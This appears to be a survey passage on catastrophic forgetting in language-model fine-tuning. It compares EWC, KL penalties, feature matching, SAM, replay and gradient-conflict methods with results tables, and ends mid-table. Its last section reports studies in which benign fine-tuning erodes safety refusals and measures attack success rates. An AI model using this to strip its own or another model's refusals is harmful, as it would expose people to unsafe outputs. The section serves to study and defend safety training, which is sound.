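*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) uses a simple model to show why training only on new data can erase an old behaviour. Suppose a share m of a model's outputs follows the old behaviour and the rest follows the new one, and the two never produce the same output. On new data, the loss is −ln(1 − m) plus a term that does not depend on m. This loss is lowest at m = 0, so training removes the old behaviour even if the model still represents it perfectly. If a share r of the training data consists of old examples, the loss is lowest at m = r.

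They contrast this with reinforcement learning towards a target distribution that contains both behaviours. This minimises the reverse KL divergence, with the current model as the first argument, and keeps the old behaviour at its share in the target. Minimising the forward KL divergence to the same target would, by their own formulas, give the same share. In this simple case, the old behaviour survives because the target includes it, regardless of the direction of the divergence.

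A forward KL penalty can be added to the same model. If the starting model had only the old behaviour, the divergence from it is −ln m, and the total loss is

−ln(1 − m) − β ln m

This is lowest at m = β/(1 + β), so β = 0.1 keeps the old behaviour in 9% of outputs, just as a 9% share of replay would. The danger is smaller for a language model than in this example, because the model can learn to use different behaviours for different prompts.

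### A KL penalty in practice

Padmanabhan and colleagues tested a KL penalty with β = 0.1, which they describe as relatively strong. They also tested their own method, DiSC, which makes KL divergence the main training objective. DiSC splits each document into an earlier part c and the sentence s that follows it, and minimises

KL(p₀(s | c) ‖ p(s))

Only the frozen starting model gets the earlier text as input. To match its predictions, the model in training has to store the content of that text in its weights. The training target is always a distribution that the starting model produces, so there is less reason for the trained model's style or other habits to change.

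The table shows scores in per cent for the news articles. The first two fine-tuning rows for each model use the learning rate at which the model learned the most new facts under ordinary fine-tuning. For the last two rows, Padmanabhan and colleagues chose the learning rate at which the model learned the most new facts while its score on each of the other three tests fell by no more than about 5 points.

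| Model and method | New facts | Instructions | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 15.5 | 80.7 | 49.9 | 78.7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 40.9 | 65.8 | 24.5 | 69.5 |
| KL penalty | 40.1 | 69.8 | 27.6 | 75.0 |
| Ordinary, rate chosen for retention | 36.3 | 76.7 | 45.2 | 81.7 |
| DiSC, rate chosen for retention | 44.2 | 77.7 | 44.3 | 76.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B before training | 20.1 | 85.3 | 20.9 | 70.1 |
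| Ordinary fine-tuning | 35.1 | 68.1 | 14.7 | 61.6 |
| KL penalty | 33.7 | 64.9 | 16.1 | 61.0 |
| Ordinary, rate chosen for retention | 33.9 | 82.0 | 20.5 | 70.1 |
| DiSC, rate chosen for retention | 44.9 | 79.1 | 19.9 | 65.2 |

In Llama, the KL penalty did worse on every measure than ordinary fine-tuning with a better-chosen learning rate. It helped a little in Qwen2.5-7B and more in the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, where the mathematics score after training was 36.2% with the penalty and 23.9% without it, though the model also learned fewer of the new facts. Padmanabhan and colleagues tried only one penalty strength and did not tune the learning rate for it, a limitation shared by many tests of L2-SP. DiSC's results suggest that KL divergence is more useful for choosing what a model should learn than as a penalty added to ordinary training.

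### Matching features

A third option is to hold the model's internal features in place. These are the lists of numbers that each layer produces for an input. LDIFS, the method from Mukhoti and colleagues, penalises the squared distance between the features before and after fine-tuning:

L_new(θ) + λ · average over x of Σ_l ‖h_l(x; θ) − h_l(x; θ₀)‖²

where h_l(x; θ) stands for the features of input x at layer l. It uses several layers because matching the last one alone did little to prevent forgetting. The penalty needs only the new task's images.

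Feature distance also has a symmetry problem. Suppose each image has two features, and fine-tuning rotates every feature vector by 90 degrees. An image at (1, 0) moves to (0, 1), a distance of 1.41, but the angles between the images' feature vectors don't change. A new classifier trained on the rotated features would do as well as one trained on the originals.

Huang, Seto and colleagues (2025), in *Proxy-FDA*, therefore preserve the relations between images. For each image i in a training batch, their method finds the images whose original features are most similar, and adds the loss

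average over j of ln(1 + exp(wᵢⱼ · (b − cos(hᵢ, hⱼ)/τ)))

Here cos(hᵢ, hⱼ) is the similarity between the current features of images i and j, and training adjusts b and τ. The weight wᵢⱼ is the similarity of the two images in the starting model, with a minus sign if they were not neighbours there. The loss pulls former neighbours together and pushes other pairs apart, whatever their labels. For instance, images of two white dogs of different breeds might be neighbours, so the loss would keep fine-tuning on breeds from erasing the model's sensitivity to colour.

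This part of the method is called FDA, for feature distribution alignment. The full version, Proxy-FDA, also trains a small network to generate artificial features, or proxies, which add variety when the new data set is small. FDA increased training time by 7% and Proxy-FDA by 17%.

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on each of ten image tasks and tested it on the others. To measure forgetting, they froze the fine-tuned image network, trained a linear classifier on its features for each of the other tasks, and compared the classifier's accuracy with that of one trained on the original model's features. This tests whether the features still contain the information needed for a task, even if the fine-tuned model no longer uses it. Mukhoti and colleagues introduced the measure because fine-tuning only CLIP's image network can leave its features misaligned with those of the text network without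 destroying the information they contain about images.

| Method | Accuracy on new task (%) | Average change on other tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 91.90 | −4.37 |
| Ordinary, output layer trained first | 91.55 | −2.59 |
| L2-SP | 90.69 | +0.29 |
| LDIFS | 91.66 | +0.86 |
| FDA | 91.86 | +1.39 |
| Proxy-FDA | 91.82 | +1.54 |

All the penalties started from a trained output layer, so the second row is the fair comparison. L2-SP removed forgetting on average but lowered accuracy on the new task by 0.9 points. The drop was largest for German traffic signs, where accuracy was 95.0% with L2-SP and 98.5% without a penalty. The feature methods kept slightly more old knowledge with hardly any loss on the new task. Their advantage was clearer on house numbers, the task that caused the most forgetting. Training on house numbers changed accuracy on the other tasks by −2.1 points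 with L2-SP, −0.3 with LDIFS and +0.9 with Proxy-FDA.

The gap was also larger when Huang and colleagues trained on three tasks in a row, first house numbers, then small photographs, then satellite scenes. After all three, accuracy on house numbers had fallen by 4.5 points with L2-SP and 0.4 points with LDIFS, but had risen by 0.9 points with Proxy-FDA.

Huang and colleagues also tracked feature distance during fine-tuning on satellite images. Methods that kept it smaller generally forgot less, but Proxy-FDA forgot less than LDIFS despite a larger distance. A measure that compares the overall arrangement of the features ranked the two correctly. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because LDIFS is designed to minimise feature distance and Proxy-FDA to preserve arrangement, so each was bound to do well on its own measure.

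*RL's Razor* independently supports the same idea. Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether Wikipedia paragraphs kept the same neighbours in the language model's internal representations after fine-tuning. On a scale where 1 means no change, similarity to the starting model was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning, although the two fine-tuned models had similar accuracy on the new task. However, distances between activations predicted forgetting no better than distances between weights.

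### Why the same distance costs some models more

Even if distance were a perfect guide to forgetting within one model, the same distance could do different amounts of damage in another. Watts and colleagues split the quadratic estimate of the damage into distance and curvature:

½ ‖δ‖² · κ, where κ = δᵀHδ/‖δ‖²

The number κ is the curvature of the old loss along the direction of the update. The weights of a model with a κ of 1 can move twice as far as those of a model with a κ of 4 for the same increase in the old loss.

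Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) tries to reduce this curvature during pretraining by guarding against the worst small change ε:

minimise over θ the maximum of L(θ + ε) for ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ

At each step, SAM first moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest. It computes the gradient there, then applies that gradient to the original weights. Each step takes about twice the computation of an ordinary one. Watts and colleagues used ρ = 0.05.

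Their simplest test added random noise to the weights, moving every layer by the same fraction of its norm, up to 2.5%. Although all the models moved equally far in relative terms, pretraining loss rose less in models trained with SAM than in ordinary models, and the gap was widest after the longest pretraining.

Fine-tuning gave the same pattern. SAM's advantage on code grew as pretraining lengthened from 12 to 192 billion tokens, and at 192 billion SAM reduced forgetting by 80%. With ordinary pretraining, extra tokens improved the starting model but eventually made it more fragile, so it could end up worse after fine-tuning than a model pretrained on fewer tokens.

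Using a higher peak learning rate in pretraining, or reducing the rate over a shorter period at the end, also lessened forgetting and took less compute. Reducing the rate over the last 5% of training gave the best trade-off between learning and forgetting, whereas reducing it over the last 20% gave the lowest pretraining loss. A developer who picks the model with the lowest pretraining loss may therefore pick one that is harder to fine-tune without forgetting.

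Watts and colleagues tested this on a larger model, OLMo-2-1B. It had already been trained on 4 trillion tokens, and they trained it on 50 billion more with either SAM or the usual optimiser. The average score on ten benchmarks was then 42.9 with SAM and 43.2 without it. They next fine-tuned both models to similar loss on the new data. With SAM, the benchmark average dropped 31% and 22% less after fine-tuning on two sets of mathematics problems, and 35% less after fine-tuning on instruction-following data. In their conclusion, they report that SAM brought no improvement on a fourth dataset, about music.

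Rounding the weights to 4 bits, which saves memory, also moves them away from their trained values. It lowered the benchmark average to 38.9 in the ordinary model and 40.6 in the SAM model. About four-fifths of the SAM model's advantage came from a single test of school mathematics, on which it scored 35.2 and the ordinary model scored 21.6.

SAM changes pretraining and EWC changes fine-tuning, so the two can be used together. Watts and colleagues fine-tuned their 60-million-weight models with EWC on code and on music, after trying five penalty strengths on code. In both cases, the model pretrained with SAM had the better learning-forgetting frontier. A flatter starting point therefore still helps when fine-tuning already protects important weights. The comparison does not show how much EWC adds for a model pretrained with SAM.

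Flatness, like distance, depends on how the weights are scaled. In the ReLU example, the largest curvature of the old loss is 2 at (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1), although the two models behave identically. But the two effects cancel for small changes. Raising b by 1% moves it by 0.01 at the first point and 0.001 at the second, where the curvatures along b are 1 and 100 respectively. Half the curvature times the squared distance is 0.00005 in both cases. A radius or penalty strength that works for one model is therefore a poor guide for another, even if both have the same architecture and scores.

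## Do these methods keep general abilities without blocking new skills?

Limiting how far the weights move can protect a large language model's general abilities. In a comparison of eleven methods on translation, elastic weight consolidation (EWC) prevented most of the loss of general ability, and the models learned to translate almost as well as those trained without it. But EWC did almost nothing to protect abilities close to the new task, such as translating in a formal tone on request.

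### Eleven methods on translation

Scholz, Thulke and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation*, group the methods by their anchor, the reference each uses for the old behaviour. Replay, EWC, its variant EWC-DR and merging use auxiliary data, a general collection of instructions and answers called Tülu 3. Merging averages the weights of a translation model with those of a model trained on the auxiliary data. Four other methods use a model's outputs on the translation data. One is a KL penalty, and the other three skip or give less weight to certain training tokens, such as those to which the starting model gives the lowest probability. LoRA, freezing the lowest layers and selective projection decay (SPD) need only the starting weights. SPD pulls a layer back only when moving farther would raise the new task's loss.

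In the first stage, they fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B Instruct to translate Amharic, Arabic or Spanish into English, using about a million sentence pairs. They measured the new skill with COMET, an automatic score that compares a translation with a reference. They measured general ability with the average score on eight tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, code and instruction-following. For each language, the table shows the EWC setting with the highest sum of the two scores.

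| Language | Translation: start | Ordinary | EWC | General: start | Ordinary | EWC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 45.6 | 71.5 | 70.9 | 44.9 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Arabic | 75.8 | 84.3 | 83.3 | 44.9 | 36.8 | 44.0 |
| Spanish | 81.3 | 86.2 | 85.9 | 44.9 | 37.9 | 44.2 |

EWC prevented about 90% of the loss of general ability when the model learned Arabic or Spanish, but only 60% when it learned Amharic, where it had far more to learn. The best penalty strength for Amharic was also a tenth of that for the other two languages.

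These results each come from a single setting, but Scholz and colleagues also plotted all 95 of their runs, which comes closer than most studies to comparing the best trade-offs each method can reach between learning and forgetting. For almost every setting of another method, some EWC setting scored higher on both translation and general ability. The few exceptions scored a few tenths of a point higher on translation but several points lower on the general tests. Most of the other methods performed much like ordinary fine-tuning.

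EWC-DR beat EWC by a wide margin in Liu and Chang's image experiments, but not here. Its best setting for Spanish kept slightly more general ability than EWC (44.7) but scored 0.9 points lower on translation. Its best setting for Amharic kept no more general ability than ordinary fine-tuning.

### What the general tests missed

The second stage used a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and a million examples of translation in both directions between English and either Spanish or Arabic. It added three tests of whether the model still follows instructions to use a formal or informal tone, to use masculine or feminine forms that differ from those in the source, or to make the translation shorter or longer. The table gives results for Spanish. The column without DROP is recalculated from the individual scores, for a reason given below.

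| Method | Translation | General average | General, without DROP | Translation controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 86.0 | 66.8 | 67.6 | 71.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 87.0 | 55.8 | 58.6 | 32.3 |
| EWC | 87.0 | 65.1 | 65.5 | 35.3 |
| SPD | 86.8 | 60.2 | 64.9 | 53.3 |
| LoRA | 86.9 | 61.3 | 60.6 | 33.2 |
| KL penalty | 86.9 | 57.8 | 59.4 | 32.1 |
| Replay, general data | 86.9 | 60.0 | 62.1 | 34.5 |
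| Replay, general and control examples | 87.0 | 60.6 | 60.5 | 67.0 |
| The same, with differently worded prompts | 87.0 | 60.9 | 60.6 | 33.7 |

Fine-tuning with EWC reduced general ability by 1.7 points, compared with 11.0 for ordinary fine-tuning, at the same translation score. For Arabic, the losses were 0.7 points with EWC and 8.3 with ordinary fine-tuning. The starting model already translated Spanish well and had only one point to gain, so the Amharic result is better evidence that EWC lets a model learn a new skill.

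DROP, which tests reasoning about the content of a passage, distorts the general average. Its scores ranged from 25.1 to 65.8 across the Spanish runs, a far wider range than on any other test, and SPD's score of 27.1 accounts for most of its gap to EWC. Without DROP, SPD comes within a point of EWC for both Spanish and Arabic. This is a strong result because SPD uses no old data, while EWC estimated its importances on 10,000 Tülu examples and the eight tests come from the Tülu 3 evaluation suite. On the 1B model, though, SPD was 3.6 to 4.6 points behind EWC for Spanish and Arabic, and DROP does not explain that gap.

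The average for the translation controls also hides a good deal.

| Control, Spanish | Starting model | Ordinary | EWC | SPD | Replay with control examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | 86.6 | 56.1 | 55.5 | 72.0 | 95.1 |
| Grammatical gender | 51.5 | 17.8 | 18.2 | 38.5 | 78.4 |
| Shorter on request | 80.4 | 21.4 | 27.1 | 58.4 | 27.3 |
| Longer on request | 70.2 | 24.5 | 37.2 | 40.6 | 27.7 |

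A model that always wrote informally would have a formality score of 50, because it would get every informal request right and every formal one wrong. Models trained with ordinary fine-tuning and EWC both scored not far above 50. The EWC model seems to have kept some control over length, but its COMET score fell from 87.0 to 74.3 when it was asked for longer translations, so much of the extra text was probably wrong.

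Replay's score of 67.0, compared with 71.1 for the starting model, combines better control of formality and gender with a loss of length control, which the 1,600 control examples didn't cover. When Scholz and colleagues replayed only gender examples, formality fell to 53.7, slightly below its score after ordinary fine-tuning.

Even on the controls it covered, replay taught the model to respond to particular prompts rather than preserving its general ability to follow such requests. Formality examples worded differently from the test prompts gave a formality score of 53.8, and reworded gender examples gave a gender score of 17.5. SPD kept part of every control without training on examples of any of them, though its average for Arabic was 39.7, compared with 66.8 for the starting model.

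### Why EWC protected one kind of ability and not the other

The simplest explanation would be that EWC rated the weights behind the controls as unimportant because general instructions and answers don't use them. Scholz and colleagues tested this by estimating importance on the control examples themselves, but the controls average was still only 34.8, and general ability fell to 58.1. Each layer's importance was also nearly the same whether they used general data or control examples, although individual weights within a layer could still differ.

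They propose instead that the outcome depends on which weights the new task needs to change. Translation training apparently has little need to change the weights behind mathematics or code, since the model reached the same translation score when EWC held those weights close to their pretrained values. The controls are part of translating, so translation training keeps updating the weights behind them.

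The form of the penalty shows why a persistent push matters. Suppose the new task pulls on a weight with a steady slope g. The weight moves until the penalty cancels the pull, which happens at a distance of g/(λF), where F is the weight's importance and λ the penalty strength. By EWC's own quadratic estimate, the old loss has then risen by

½F · (g/(λF))² = g²/(2λ²F)

If the new task pulls one of two equally important weights ten times as hard as the other, that weight therefore causes a hundred times as much damage. Raising λ tenfold would bring the damage back down, but it would also restrain every other weight that translation needs. At 8B, all three EWC runs reported for each language used λ = 1,000, so it isn't clear how much a stronger penalty would have reduced translation quality or whether it would have preserved performance on the controls.

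Scholz and colleagues did not measure how far individual weights moved, and they call their explanation a hypothesis. SPD's results limit how much it can explain. If translating well and following the controls required incompatible settings of the same weights, SPD could not have avoided half of the loss in Spanish with a translation score only 0.2 points lower. A better explanation may be that some settings work well for both, but EWC's fixed importances don't lead training to them.

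The KL penalty failed for a different reason. It compared the model's outputs with the starting model's only on the translation training data, which contained no mathematics and no requests about tone or gender. The other methods anchored to outputs had the same limitation. One of them skips tokens that contradict a confident prediction, but there was fewer than one such token per batch, so it was practically ordinary fine-tuning. The study did not include a KL penalty computed on control prompts, which would be a fairer test of whether keeping outputs close to the starting model's can preserve the controls.

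In *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) looked more directly at conflicts over individual weights. They tested each model on a benchmark, trained it on the questions it got wrong, and counted how many questions it had answered correctly before training but got wrong afterwards. The questions it already answered correctly and those it was trained on came from the same source and had the same format, so they probably rely on many of the same weights.

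For each old question, the researchers multiplied its gradient by the gradient of the new questions, weight by weight, and summed the products. A negative sum means that a small step towards the new answers makes the old one less likely. They ranked the questions with negative sums by how negative the sum was. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, Qwen2.5-1.5B forgot 48.9% of the third with the strongest conflict and 1.4% of the third with the weakest. About half of the model's weights had conflicting gradients, roughly what chance would give, but their products added up to −1,851, compared with +692 for the weights that agreed, so the strength of the conflict mattered more than the number of conflicting weights.

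The next table shows the percentage of new questions learned, then the percentage of old questions forgotten, for the same model.

| Method | General knowledge | Medicine | Science | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 24.8 / 21.4 | 27.1 / 46.5 | 32.1 / 9.3 | 31.6 / 19.8 |
| EWC | 24.2 / 20.3 | 23.4 / 36.8 | 26.9 / 17.2 | 35.7 / 8.5 |
| A-GEM | 19.1 / 0.5 | 22.0 / 0.2 | 34.0 / 0.3 | 30.9 / 0.1 |
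| CPL | 24.8 / 0.0 | 27.4 / 0.0 | 50.3 / 0.0 | 54.0 / 0.0 |

A-GEM projects each update to remove its conflict with the old questions. CPL, Yang and colleagues' own method, freezes every weight whose old and new gradients conflict. Both nearly eliminated forgetting, while EWC clearly reduced it on common sense, increased it on science and changed it little on general knowledge. EWC may have done worse partly because it leaves out the slope of the old loss, which isn't zero when a model answers a question correctly but without full confidence.

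However, the comparison gives the gradient methods an advantage, because CPL used the old questions throughout training and the table measures forgetting on those same questions. When only some of the old questions were available, CPL reduced forgetting by 59% to 82% compared with ordinary fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues report that this was still better than replaying the same questions.

### A penalty that made no difference

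The results in *When Synthetic Data Hurts* (Murtaza, Nie and colleagues, 2026) seem at first to support every kind of penalty equally. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, to find the right skills for a task among 34,396. Each skill is a short written procedure that an AI agent looks up when it has a task to do. All but 157 of the 13,271 training examples were synthetic, so training could have made the model better at synthetic tasks and worse at real ones.

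They tried four penalties, all with LoRA. L2-init applies L2-SP to the LoRA matrices, and EWC acts on the same matrices. Embedding anchoring keeps the model's skill vectors close to the original ones. Distillation is a KL penalty on the model's scores for the candidate skills. The table shows recall, the share of the correct skills that appear in the model's first ten suggestions.

| Training | 21 real tasks | 10 real tasks | 2,414 synthetic tasks |
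|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.549 | 0.850 | 0.534 |
| "Aggressive" LoRA, rank 16, no penalty | 0.507 | 0.650 | 0.577 |
| Gentle LoRA, rank 8, L2-init | 0.540 | 0.850 | 0.608 |
| Gentle LoRA, rank 8, EWC | 0.540 | 0.850 | 0.607 |
| Gentle LoRA, rank 8, embedding anchoring | 0.540 | 0.850 | 0.608 |
| Gentle LoRA, rank 8, distillation | 0.540 | 0.850 | 0.608 |
| Gentle LoRA, rank 8, no penalty | 0.539 | 0.850 | 0.610 |

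The last row, from a sweep in the appendix, suggests that the penalties were not what preserved performance on real tasks, although Murtaza and colleagues credit them with it. The aggressive run also had twice the rank, four times the learning rate and more trainable matrices. With gentle settings and no penalty, the model did just as well. Raising the rank to 16 at the low learning rate reduced recall on the ten real tasks to 0.800, and no strength of the anchoring penalty up to 0.3 changed that figure.

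As defined in the paper, L2-init and EWC both divide the penalty by the number of trainable parameters, which helps explain the lack of effect. With a million parameters, the penalty's gradient for each one is only two millionths of its displacement, multiplied by λ and, for EWC, by the parameter's importance. The four penalties may therefore have performed identically because they were all too weak to matter much.

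One test set has only ten tasks, so a single task can change recall by as much as 0.1. Murtaza and colleagues therefore added six public search benchmarks. On FiQA, a set of questions about finance, recall was 0.476 for the starting model, 0.465 to 0.470 with the four penalties, and 0.365 and 0.376 for two aggressive runs. This is good evidence that the gentle recipe retains old abilities, but not that the penalties cause the retention.

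### EWC against replay

Replay and EWC have each outperformed the other in a large comparison. Scholz and colleagues found that EWC kept more general ability than replaying the full Tülu collection of about 909,000 prompts, and that replay tripled the training time. In continual pretraining, where developers keep training a model on new text as it appears, replay did much better than EWC.

Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, trained models on web pages collected in 114 monthly batches from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained a 3-billion-weight model on 110 billion tokens from the first month, then on 330 billion more split equally among the other 113 months. The table shows how much each model's loss exceeded that of a model trained on all months together, so lower is better. The last two columns give the same measure for older documentation for PyTorch, a fast-changing software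 library, and for older mathematics questions.

| Method | Web text, older months | Web text, current month | PyTorch, older | Mathematics, older |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.082 | −0.011 | −0.020 | 0.048 |
| Learning rate lowered over the years | 0.058 | −0.002 | 0.012 | 0.023 |
| KL penalty | 0.082 | −0.011 | −0.028 | 0.049 |
| EWC | 0.055 | 0.011 | 0.055 | 0.014 |
| Replay, half of each batch | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.020 | 0.000 |
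| Replay, equal share for every month | 0.001 | 0.044 | 0.106 | −0.025 |

Replaying old text in half of each batch gave better results than EWC on both older and current web text, even though it halved the amount of new text used in training. EWC preserved only slightly more old knowledge than lowering the learning rate did, and it was worse for learning the current month. In a shorter run with 220 billion tokens, replay was worse than EWC on the current month (0.042 against 0.032, where lower is better) but caused less than half as much forgetting.

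Several differences could explain why the two studies disagree. Li, Armandpour and colleagues replayed the model's actual training data and measured forgetting on held-out text from the same source. Scholz and colleagues replayed a dataset assembled by other developers, so the model was partly learning that dataset's answers instead of rehearsing its own. Li, Armandpour and colleagues also applied EWC over 113 successive updates, while Scholz and colleagues applied it in a single round of fine-tuning. Errors in EWC's quadratic approximation have more chance to accumulate over many updates.

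Retention isn't always desirable. Retaining text from before PyTorch's 2016 release made the models worse at predicting PyTorch documentation. EWC and replay both did worse than ordinary training on that documentation, and EWC did worse than half-batch replay. Both methods helped on mathematics, where old pages stay useful.

A smaller study of continual pretraining found that EWC can even help with the new material. In *Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2*, Šliogeris, Daniušis and Nakvosas (2025) trained a Gemma2 model with 2 billion weights on Lithuanian web text. EWC preserved scores on all seven English benchmarks and improved them on five of the seven Lithuanian versions. Without EWC, the model often scored worse than before training, even in Lithuanian. These benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning that the model already had in English, so protecting those abilities could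 help in Lithuanian too.

Šliogeris and colleagues did not compare EWC with replay or with a lower learning rate. Their learning rate was 0.0002, 200 times the rate Scholz and colleagues used for full fine-tuning. A lower rate might have prevented some of the forgetting without EWC.

Replay can also speed up learning. *Forgetting in Language Models* reports that a model trained with replay could be trained at a high learning rate and still forget little, so it needed fewer steps to reach a given loss on new data.

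*The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) combines replay of substitute data with a KL penalty. At a penalty strength of 0.001, the model learned as much as with standard LoRA fine-tuning and forgot less than a seventh as much on average. At 0.01, it hardly forgot anything but learned slightly less.

### Faults that distort these comparisons

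Many papers use EWC as a baseline without showing that they chose a suitable penalty strength (λ). *Parameter Importance-Driven Continual Learning for Foundation Models* (2025) sets λ to 0.5. *Modeling Bilingual Learning Through LLM Training* (2026) uses 20, the default in code it adapted from earlier work, and did not record how large the penalty was during training. Scholz and colleagues' best values on the 1B model were 100 and 1,000. These values aren't directly comparable because programs scale the parameter importances differently, so each study needs to search for its own λ.

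Testing a range of penalty strengths can show whether the penalty has any effect. Šliogeris and colleagues tried six EWC strengths from 0 to 10¹². At zero the model forgot, and at 10¹² it barely changed from its starting state, so the useful values had to lie in between. Without those two end points, a poor result could mean either that EWC failed or that the penalty was too weak to have much effect. The KL penalty in *TiC-LM* may have been too weak, since its results on web text match those of ordinary training to the third decimal place. Li, Armandpour and colleagues tuned their methods on only the first ten months to keep the test realistic. The models had little to forget by then, which could favour a penalty too weak for the years that followed.

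With tuning, EWC can do well even on top of LoRA. On a sequence of language tasks with T5-large, *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning* (2026) reports average accuracy of 76.4% for EWC combined with LoRA and 75.0% for O-LoRA, an earlier method designed for learning tasks in sequence. The paper also plots retention against new learning for a range of λ, which is more informative than either average.

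Comparisons also go wrong when the methods have learned different amounts, because a method can forget less by learning less, as *From Weights to Features* (2026) notes. Sanyal, Prairie and colleagues (2025) show how much this can affect a ranking in *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting*. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on six new image tasks and ranked methods by the average of old and new accuracy.

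| Method | Old task (%) | New tasks (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 19.6 | 89.1 | 54.6 |
| L2 penalty | 34.8 | 88.1 | 61.5 |
| Averaging with the starting weights | 54.2 | 80.2 | 67.2 |
| Training only the output layer | 69.8 | 73.6 | 71.6 |
| FLOW | 65.2 | 83.9 | 74.6 |

Sanyal and colleagues' method, FLOW, which gives more weight to training examples that the starting model already handles well, came first. Training only the output layer came second. It forgets nothing because it leaves the rest of the network unchanged, but it learned the least. The L2 penalty came fourth, although it recovered 15 points on the old task and lost one point on the new ones. A stronger penalty would presumably have moved it towards the lower rows, but the table doesn't show whether it would have ended up above or below them.

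The hardest flaw to detect in an evaluation is that it doesn't measure the ability the model lost. After ordinary fine-tuning on Spanish, Scholz and colleagues' 8B model scored 87.4 on translation between English and German, compared with 87.6 before, but its formality score in German fell from 94.0 to 58.8 and its gender score from 57.0 to 9.2. A general test of instruction-following would not have revealed the problem under EWC either. The EWC model scored 72.1 on that test, not far below the starting model's 78.7, but its control over tone and gender in Spanish was no better than after ordinary fine-tuning.

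## Does staying close preserve safety training?

Keeping weights near their starting values gives safety training only modest protection. In one comparison of six methods, a safety-trained Llama-2-7B gave unsafe answers to 66% of harmful requests after ordinary fine-tuning on school mathematics. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) reduced this to 45%, while three methods that stored a few hundred safety examples brought it below 1%. Methods that limit weight changes work better when they use harmful requests to help choose which directions to restrict, though the evidence for the newest of these methods is incomplete.

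### How harmless data weakens refusals

In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the new data contain nothing harmful. Llama-2 chat models complied with more harmful requests after training on Alpaca, an ordinary collection of instructions and answers. The researchers suggested two possible causes: forgetting, and a tension between being helpful and being harmless.

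Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, examined 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion weights. Compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 points in 84 of them. The effect depended heavily on the type of training data. In LoRA runs on seven of the models, training on Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 runs, and training on two other instruction datasets did so in 18 and 15 of 21 runs. Training on medical exam questions never weakened refusals, and training on school mathematics did so in only one model, OLMo-2-13B, where compliance rose by 23 to 35 points.

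Full fine-tuning damaged safety training more than LoRA did. On the same two models and instruction data, compliance ended between 41% and 84% after full fine-tuning and between 23% and 59% after LoRA. Changing only the random seed shifted compliance by up to 26 percentage points.

A model that refuses less may no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may still distinguish them and comply anyway. To find out which, Cao and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers of a model's internal activations, on each original model and applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. They probed the activations at the last token of the request and at the last token of the fixed text that follows it, just before the answer begins.

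At the end of the request, the probes separated harmful from harmless requests as well as before in every model, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests. Just before the answer, the separation had fallen to a median of 38% of its original value in models with weakened refusals and 87% in the others. The more a model's compliance had risen, the less separation remained at that point (rank correlation −0.87).

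Harmless fine-tuning therefore seems to leave models able to recognize harm but to disrupt the step that turns that recognition into a refusal. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) uses the geometry of the safety loss to argue for a similar account, and *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found that three audio models still detected harmful content after they had stopped refusing it. But the probe results are correlational, and on requests from unfamiliar sources the separation at the end of the request fell to 84%.

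The same study gives another example where distance does not measure forgetting. In models with weakened refusals, activations at the end of a request had moved by about half the gap between the averages for harmful and harmless requests, but the separation between the two groups was unchanged.

Safety scores can be misleading. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models with LoRA for five passes through each of five data sets. Unsafe answers generally became more common in the first two passes and then less common. Llama-3.1-8B trained on school mathematics scored as safer than the original on one set of harmful prompts and less safe on another. Models trained on multiple-choice questions often answered harmful requests with a single letter, and the judge model, Llama Guard, rated many of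 these meaningless replies as unsafe.

### EWC, distillation, replay and merging compared

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, treat the loss of refusals as a case of catastrophic forgetting, with safety training as the old task. They first trained Llama-2-7B on 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and 5,000 harmless requests that merely look harmful. They then fine-tuned it with LoRA on school mathematics, on judging the sentiment of film reviews, or on writing code, and tried six methods of preserving the refusals:

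- EWC estimates each weight's importance on the safety data.
- Learning without Forgetting (LwF) is a form of distillation that works by matching features. It penalises the squared distance between the last layer's features before and after fine-tuning, and uses only the new task's data.
- A-GEM stores safety examples and removes the part of each update that would raise the loss on them.
- Dark experience replay (DER) stores harmful requests together with the scores the safety-trained model gave to each possible token, and penalises departures from those scores.
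- Refresh Learning replays stored refusals. Before each learning step it takes a small step that raises the loss, mostly by changing weights with low Fisher information.
- MagMax merges models after training. For each weight, it compares the change from the base model after safety training with the change after both stages, and keeps the larger.

The three methods that store examples kept 5% as many as the new data contains, which is 250 for mathematics and sentiment and 500 for code. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get an answer Llama Guard judges unsafe, averaged over three sets of requests. Each cell below gives that rate, then the score on the new task, both in per cent. The rows are ordered from highest to lowest average attack success rate.

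| Method, harmless data | Mathematics | Sentiment | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
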